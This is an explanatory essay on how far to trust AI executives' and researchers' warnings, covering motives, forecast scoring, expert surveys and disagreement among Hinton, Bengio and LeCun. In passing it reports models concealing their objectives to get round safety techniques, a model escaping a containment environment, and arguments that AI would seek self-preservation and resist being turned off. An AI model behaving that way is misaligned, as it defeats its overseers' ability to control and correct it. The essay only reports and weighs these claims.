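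Even a long-held belief doesn't explain why someone repeats it at a particular moment. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A six-month pause for the leading companies would have suited a new competitor very well, although as far as anyone can tell, Musk was sincere about the danger before he had an AI company of his own. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but not that Musk or Altman is. Musk's and Altman's early statements alone can't settle that question.

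The warnings themselves don't settle the question either. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement", and Karpf observes that readers will find either responsibility or a sales pitch in the September essay, depending on whether they already think Amodei is responsible or a huckster.

Warning that AI may kill people is probably a poor way to sell software, since a company has easier ways to show an office manager that its chatbot is clever. Using such warnings to gain regulation is risky, because a frightened government may choose a ban or nationalisation over the audits the company prefers. But a risky strategy isn't necessarily a stupid one, and executives who sincerely believe in the danger might also notice that talking about it attracts staff and careful customers. Alexander's argument counts against a conspiracy, but not against this more ordinary mixture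 of motives.

### What the warnings have cost

Companies' lawyers worry about public warnings, which suggests that warning is not purely profitable. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own acknowledgments that the technology might someday destroy humanity. Such acknowledgments help plaintiffs show that a company knew about a danger and went ahead.

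The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). They are suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models.

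The lawsuit is only limited evidence that speaking candidly about AI's dangers hurts a company. A suit that seeks to freeze an industry is unlikely to succeed. The plaintiffs also sued Meta, whose chief executive has said much less about extinction than Amodei or Musk, so saying less did not protect the company from being sued. Still, an executive who invented the danger for commercial reasons would have needlessly given his opponents their evidence.

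The prospectus contains more warnings, which are a different kind of evidence. Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, Ortutay reports. Anthropic's warnings run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company tells investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also tells them that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

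A company has a strong reason to write these pages even if it thinks the risks are remote. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a prospectus leaves out, but hardly ever over one that it exaggerates. American law usually protects companies when their honest forecasts turn out wrong, but that protection does not cover a company's first share offering. The length of the list therefore reflects caution about lawsuits more than alarm about AI. The list also counts against the idea that executives talk about doom only in speeches, where they risk little by doing so.

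*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in the same document that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Sacks's attack suggests that this fear is realistic. But the company's most expensive dispute with the government came from its refusal to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, after that refusal, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, but it isn't evidence either way about whether its warnings of catastrophe are sincere.

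The warnings may also have reduced public goodwill toward the industry. In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) partly blames "fearmongering" for the rise in public concern found by a Pew survey in June. In that survey, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But people had many other reasons to become more negative about AI in those five years, and neither the survey nor Tangermann separates the effect of the warnings from the effects of those other reasons.

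An experiment could test whether warnings about AI help sell it. Researchers could show randomly chosen managers an executive's warning about extinction, an ordinary product claim or nothing, then ask them to choose software for their firm with real money. If the warning works as marketing by making AI seem powerful, the managers who read it should buy more. The closest result so far points the other way, since Brodeur and colleagues found that people who read bad news about AI's energy use planned to use chatbots less. But high energy use doesn't make a product seem more capable, so that study is a poor test of the idea.

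### Building what one calls dangerous

For many listeners, the executives' behaviour damages their credibility more than any theory about their motives. These listeners ask why Amodei is building AI if he really thinks there is a one in four chance that its future goes "really, really badly".

Research on climate advocates suggests how much this sort of inconsistency can damage credibility. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys in which people read about a climate researcher who advised others to fly less, save energy at home or use public transport. Descriptions of the researcher's own carbon footprint varied. People who read about a large footprint found the researcher far less credible and were less willing to follow the advice,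 whether or not they thought climate change was important.

*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), by the same three researchers, found that a large footprint also reduced support for the public policies that the advocate favoured. This is closer to Amodei's position, since he is asking for laws rather than changes in his listeners' habits. The paper also found that advocates who had cut a large footprint avoided most of the damage. If the same holds for AI, a six-week delay might do more for Amodei's credibility than another essay, provided people hear about it and don't think it trivial.

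Other research makes Amodei's position look less bad. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a practice implies that you don't engage in it. In the paper's experiments, people did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted to doing what they condemned, and Amodei is open about building AI. But the faults admitted in those experiments did not endanger the people judging them, so the finding may not apply to him.

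Inconsistency is a poor guide to whether the warning is true. A climate scientist's flights are not evidence about whether the planet is warming. An AI executive's conduct is slightly more informative, because people seldom build what they expect to kill them, but he may think that others will build it if he doesn't. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% with Anthropic closed and its competitors carrying on, and 22% with Anthropic open and improving their habits, it would make sense for the company to stay open and sound the alarm. If Anthropic's presence mostly speeds up the race, the second figure might be 28%, and the company should close. Nobody can measure either probability, and few people have a stronger financial interest than Amodei in believing that Anthropic's presence reduces the risk.

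Amodei writes in the second essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on someone recognizing when that point has been reached, so the outside evaluators are more important than they first appear. Karpf doubts that they can do the job. He says that entry-level staff at Anthropic earn around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of that would soon apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid the same would depend on the industry's own funders. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, and points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent work inside banks because the law requires it.

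## Whose predictions about AI have come true?

AI company leaders have mostly been right about the direction of AI progress but have expected it to happen too quickly. Most academics, professional forecasters and sceptics have underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. Predictions of mass unemployment have not come true so far, but the best-known one runs until 2030.

### How to score a forecast

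To be scored fairly, a prediction needs a date and a test that both sides would accept before they know the outcome. "AI will transform medicine" has neither. It also needs a probability, because someone who says that a thing *may* happen is never wrong. And the scorer has to choose the forecasts before seeing how they turned out. If a thousand people each make a different wild guess, a few will be right, and a list of only those few will make lucky guessers look skilled.

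Published lists of AI predictions tend to fail that last condition. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements, six of them by Elon Musk, more than anyone else. Since the list contains only misses, it can't show how often he is right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also includes successes, but it covers the "loudest public predictions", and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. The blogger jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. She warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely than others to expect impressive things.

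When forecasters do give probabilities, researchers usually use the *Brier score* to compare their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose an executive and an economist each estimate the chances of three events next year: an AI wins a mathematics medal, a robotaxi crosses the country unaided, and a large bank replaces half its staff. The executive gives each event a 90% chance, the economist gives each 40%, and only the medal win happens.

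Executive: (0.1² + 0.9² + 0.9²) / 3 ≈ 0.54

Economist: (0.6² + 0.4² + 0.4²) / 3 ≈ 0.23

The economist wins easily, but her score is barely better than the 0.25 anyone would get by saying 50% every time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two qualities that improve the score. One is *calibration*, meaning that events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. The other is *resolution*, or giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The economist's calibration is decent, but she has no resolution, because she gave all three events the same chance. Someone who had said 80%, 10% and 10% would have scored 0.02.

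### Well-known claims and their deadlines

Famous speakers rarely give probabilities, so most of their claims can be judged only roughly. The table shows where some of these claims stood in early December 2026.

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | A car will drive itself from coast to coast | 2017 | Missed |
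| Elon Musk | A million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence, "next year for sure" at the latest | End of 2026 | Open |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
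| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2030 | Open |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians are "likely" within a year | 2026 | Came true |
| Gary Marcus, critic of language models, 2025 | No AI will do more than four of a set list of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Came true |

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. He didn't say whose code he meant. The most favourable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own, which Ryan Greenblatt tested in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* A little over seven months after the forecast, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of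 the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared code, although a few teams had reached 90%.

Greenblatt took "three to six months" to imply a chance of about 65% that it would happen within six months, which gives Amodei a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42, for this forecast. But the forecast was more late than wrong, since in June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged production code (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits the quotation, which had been saved for a year in the expectation that it would look laughable, and concludes that AI may well be writing 90% of all new lines. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had answered Amodei within days that the share would be "more like 20-30%" (Fortune, 2025). At Anthropic, at least, Krishna's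 figure was soon much further from the truth than Amodei's.

Amodei's later statements hurt his credibility more than the missed forecast. Greenblatt quotes him telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, that it was true "on many teams". This reluctance to admit a mistake concerned Greenblatt more than the bold forecast did, and he praised Amodei for making a claim that people could check. In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", a margin wide enough to excuse almost any miss on a forecast of three to six months.

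Altman's claim about agents shows how a hedge can be dropped when a prediction is scored. In January 2025 he said that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its heading changes "may" to "will", and the AI Forecast Ledger counts the claim as a miss. A single company with one useful agent would satisfy the first part of his prediction, and he never specified how much output had to change to satisfy the second.

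Musk's claims about cars are much easier to judge, since robotaxis can be counted. He missed both dates. He had also said that his company Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would be unsupervised, but it launched with safety drivers. His forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 is harder to grade, because AI was already better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. jessicata calls the forecast mostly false.

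In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) suggests that when AI company leaders promise something in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen. This rule works fairly well for Amodei's forecast about code, but it would have been little help with Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars. Todd also derived it from 18 months in which AI advanced unusually fast.

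"People should stop training radiologists now," Hinton said in 2016, because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. Those figures show that the advice was bad, but they are a weaker test of the forecast, since hospitals might need more radiologists even if software read scans better than people do. By 2021 software could match specialists on some narrow tasks, such as finding breast cancer on a mammogram, but no system could do the whole job.

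### Sceptics and mathematics

Sceptics have been most wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Schmidt predicted the kind of progress that AI has since made in the subject, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth $1 million each. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

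Many AI researchers shared Marcus's doubts. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Researchers had done better in an earlier survey, in which 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that as a group they had got the pace "just right".

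Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he gave only a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027. If the Navier–Stokes solution counts, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.86 (lower is better). Aidan McLau, an enthusiast on jessicata's list, thought it 60% likely that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. He was wrong, but his forecast has a better score of 0.36.

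Sceptics seem to be more accurate about what AI can't do yet than about what it will never do. Marcus was right that no system would manage more than four of the listed tasks by the end of 2025. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) still thinks he was probably right in 2025 that language models could not yet compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He had also written that year that they might be unsuited to such forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. He has withdrawn that claim because they now solve important open problems in mathematics.

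### Specialists against superforecasters

A forecasting tournament gives many people the same questions in advance, which avoids the problem of picking famous claims. The idea goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored a tournament that showed some people forecast much better than others. The best forecasters, who were generalists, became known as *superforecasters*.

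In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have answers so far. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
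|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad, their 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, and the other group's 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

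Across all the settled questions, though, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and specialists were even more over-optimistic about the price of green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two crude rules, assuming that nothing will change and assuming that the current trend will continue. Expecting little change works well when most of the questions are about rare events and slow-moving quantities, but badly for something that improves as fast as AI.

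Specialists also seem to learn faster from their mistakes about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in which machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI scores on MATH and other tests. By the second year the researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low.

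The latest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks specialists, superforecasters and the public about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI published the solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, less than a year later. Todd, who is on the panel, reports that he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists also expected AI to complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April.

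Todd thinks his mistake was partly arithmetical. On a curve of steady doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Murphy and colleagues noted that the panel's forecasts fell far short of the company leaders' warnings about superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared those forecasts with Amodei's claim that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". That claim has until the end of 2027 to come true. The experts' record on mathematics is a reason to take it more seriously than the headline suggests, though mathematics is only one of the things it covers and is unusually easy to check.

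### What has happened to jobs

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could "wipe out half of entry level white collar jobs", as an interviewer put it to him two months later (The Singju Post, 2025). He told Axios that this could happen within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Because he said "could" and gave no probability, people will be able to argue even in 2030 about whether he was wrong.

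So far little of it has happened. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon (2026), in *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, reports on a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed American adults, conducted from 30 July to 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. Dixon calls himself a pessimist about AI and was surprised that so few had lost jobs. The official unemployment rate was 4.1% when the survey began. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by this point.

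The survey almost certainly misses some job losses because it included only people who had a job. It left out anyone who lost work to AI in 2025 and is still looking, as well as graduates who never got a first job because firms had stopped hiring beginners. Such hiring cuts are one of the likeliest ways for entry-level jobs to disappear. Workers also can't always tell whether they lost a job because of AI, as Dixon points out.

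Even a perfect survey in the summer of 2026 couldn't settle a forecast that runs to 2030. Suppose entry-level office jobs make up 10% of all jobs, and Amodei is exactly right that half of them, or 5% of all jobs, will vanish in five years. If the losses double each year, the first year accounts for only 1/31 of the total (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31). That is 0.16% of all jobs, or about two people in a group of 1,250, so at this stage a correct forecast of heavy job losses could look almost the same as a false one. If the losses came evenly instead, a fifth of them would have happened in the first year, and the lack of any large effect would already count against his forecast.

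### From what AI can do to what it does to society

Whether claims about jobs, profits or public opinion come true depends on how people and firms respond to AI as well as on what it can do, so someone can forecast AI's abilities well and these outcomes poorly, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered both kinds of question. Most of them expected rapid progress, and their median forecasts on tests of AI's abilities were good. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 88% on a test of fixing software faults, where the result was 80.9%. On a test of hacking skills, however, it was 20 points too low.

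The same people did much worse on AI's wider effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Three-quarters of the forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that highly advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, so they may have assumed that other people would soon share their worry. Epoch AI suggests they also did worse because they had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

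Amodei's forecast about code shows that AI can do most of a task without raising productivity by nearly as much. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, its engineers would get less than twice as much done. If an engineer spends 30% of the week typing code and the rest on design, meetings and checking, an AI that takes over nine-tenths of the typing saves at most 27% of the week. The engineer then gets about 1.4 times as much done. Amodei said at the March event that programmers would still have to make the design decisions, but many people took "90 percent of the code" to mean that AI would do the work of 90% of programmers.

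Accuracy about the near future also does not show whose view of the distant future to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters held the whole range of opinions on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The long-term outcomes are not yet known, so these forecasters may still turn out to be right about the longer term on questions where they agree. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

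The same doubt applies to AI forecasting systems, which are now about as good as the best human forecasters on standard questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to other kinds of question, such as what will happen if a particular party wins an election.

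Many warnings about AI's social effects are conditional in this way. Amodei said in March 2025 that what happens to jobs "depends on the policy choices that we make". If a government acts on the warning and prevents the job losses, his forecast will be listed as another failed prediction.

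## Which academics should a layperson believe?

A layperson can seldom tell which academic is right about AI, but can often work out which are in a position to know. General trust in scientists is not enough to decide whom to believe. Independent scientists ranked first in the surveys of trust, but Americans rate scientists who work on AI below both climate scientists and scientists in general.

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found this in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which surveyed a panel chosen to represent US adults. Panel members rated climate scientists in November 2023, and AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each time, between 1,538 and 1,716 people scored 13 statements from 1 to 5. The statements measure five factors: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, self-correction and benefit. The table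 gives the average scores for seven of the statements, and a higher score is always more favourable.

| Statement | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Are trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| Avoid cutting corners | 3.12 | 2.80 | 2.91 |
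| Are unbiased in their area | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.29 | 3.34 | 3.88 |

AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, part of the prudence factor, and Walter and colleagues think worry about these consequences drives the overall result. But AI scientists trail scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and by only 0.26 on competence. Americans seem fairly sure that AI scientists know their subject, but much less sure that they mean well.

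Politics explains little of how people view AI scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists and 2% for AI scientists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Dror Walter concludes that AI has not become politicised, "at least not yet". In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) also found little difference between the parties. Their later survey of 2,519 adults, in October 2025, found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. Both surveys came before Trump called the safety concerns a hoax.

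The low ratings are compatible with first place in the trust surveys, because a group with a middling score of 2.97 out of 5 can still be trusted more than Congress. People who hear "AI scientist" may also think of OpenAI employees, whom the word "independent" excludes.

### Five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who contradict each other: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

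Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun make a good test case, because they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio think AI could endanger civilisation. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty. LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero, as Severin Field notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

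LeCun argues that engineers can build safeguards into an AI's objectives, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Hinton and Bengio reply that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gain control and to stop people from turning it off. Most of the claims that would settle this are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that only specialists can check them. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is a modest sign that the first knows more. Speed and polish are less reliable signs, because a debater can practise them.

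Laypeople can also sometimes check a specialist claim later, even if they can't follow the reasoning behind it. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, anyone can understand that in the Hugging Face incident a model got out of an environment meant to contain it. That supports Hinton and Bengio's view that AI is hard to control, although such an escape is far less serious than the end of civilisation.

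Credentials give a layperson little reason to believe one of the three over the others. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize and Bengio is the world's most cited living scientist, but both distinctions are for research and aren't evidence of good judgement about catastrophes. Their interests differ more. LeCun runs an AI company that strict rules might hurt. Bengio founded a non-profit in 2025 to develop safer AI, and it relies on donors who take the danger seriously. Hinton, who has retired from Google, probably has the least to gain.

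Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. All three men defended neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues doubted them, so their greatest success doesn't help a novice choose between them. Hinton was wrong about radiologists. LeCun said in 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but within a year ChatGPT could answer such questions. None of them has a record of forecasting events like the one they disagree about.

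Together, these clues slightly favour Hinton and Bengio. They don't justify treating Bengio's 20% as a measurement, and a layperson has even less reason to treat LeCun's near-zero as one.

### When ten experts count as one

Goldman shows that the number of experts on a side can be very weak evidence, so Hinton and Bengio's two-to-one majority may add little to the case for siding with them.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is serious. A professor would warn of it 80% of the time if it were serious and 40% of the time if it weren't, so her warning raises the listener's estimate to 33%. A warning from a second professor who is just as reliable and studied the question separately raises it to 50%, and a third such warning raises it to 67%.

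Now suppose the second professor repeats whatever the first one says. He would have joined in whether or not the danger was serious, so the estimate stays at 33%, and ten more like him would leave it there. What matters is this ratio:

P(second warns, given that the first warned and the danger is serious) / P(second warns, given that the first warned and the danger is not serious)

A second professor's warning adds nothing if the second professor is just as likely to agree with the first when she is wrong as when she is right, even if they agree only 40% of the time. Partial independence helps a little. If a colleague checks the first professor's reasoning, and would agree 90% of the time if she were right and 80% if she were wrong, the colleague's agreement raises the probability that she is right from 33% to 36%.

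In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle is not always true and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for instance, because followers choose whom to follow. A student who repeats all her professor's opinions on AI has no separate evidence about AI, but if she chose him after comparing him with several others, her choice is some evidence that he is reliable.

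Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have known one another for decades and draw on much the same research, so Bengio's agreement with Hinton is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be. It is still some evidence, because LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory and disagrees with him, so people close to Hinton evidently don't just adopt his views.

### What AI researchers expect

A survey of a whole field is better than a list of famous names, because nobody has picked the respondents to suit an argument. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those contacted.

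Each respondent answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Probability that this outcome results from | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

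Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. People often shorten this to "half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction", which leaves out disempowerment. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Most respondents (68%) also thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

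The answers are too unstable for anyone to rely on the exact figures. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be likelier than all the ways together, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so the group was inconsistent even though no individual was. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending partly on whether they first saw the odds of some rare events.

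A more familiar worry is that 85% of those invited didn't reply, and researchers who fear AI may be more likely to answer. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, gives several reasons in its *FAQ* to doubt that this matters much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The best reason is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so can't have been drawn to the survey by fear of AI, also gave a median of 5%.

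Self-selection can make a large difference elsewhere. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose to attend a talk on the subject. Before anyone spoke, its median answer to a version of the first question was about ten times the researchers', though the different wording probably explains part of the gap.

The 2023 survey is still the usual benchmark, though it is old for such a fast-moving field. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), for example, compares the researchers' answers with those of 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models illustrate Goldman's problem with numbers. They learned from much of the same text, probably including news of the survey, so their 241 answers may provide little more evidence than one would.

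Individual researchers' figures are even harder to compare. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists some from people who have worked at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures are compatible with a much lower estimate if there is a slowdown.

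Even a careful institute can misreport what its experts said. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. That percentage can differ from the chance of rapid progress, because an expert who is 90% sure of rapid progress might expect nearly the whole panel to choose "rapid", or only a bare majority. An update to *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected its wording.

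### Tools or agents

Field tried to find out why experts disagree so much. He invited 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 replied, two-thirds of them academics. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think people could always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

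Those who held the "tool" view knew less about AI safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew at least a fair amount about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things such as self-preservation. Among people familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest.

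Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but his evidence is fairly weak. The largest correlation he reports between knowing a safety concept and rejecting a "tool" belief is 0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variation in answers. People who already fear AI also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. When he gave respondents a passage to read about AI, their views barely changed. Unfamiliarity also can't explain LeCun's scepticism, because he has argued with safety researchers for years.

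The disagreement is partial. In the same survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wastes time. A layperson can put more weight on these answers than on either side's estimate of the probability of doom, although the survey may overstate the agreement because its response rate was 10%.

### Who pays the professors

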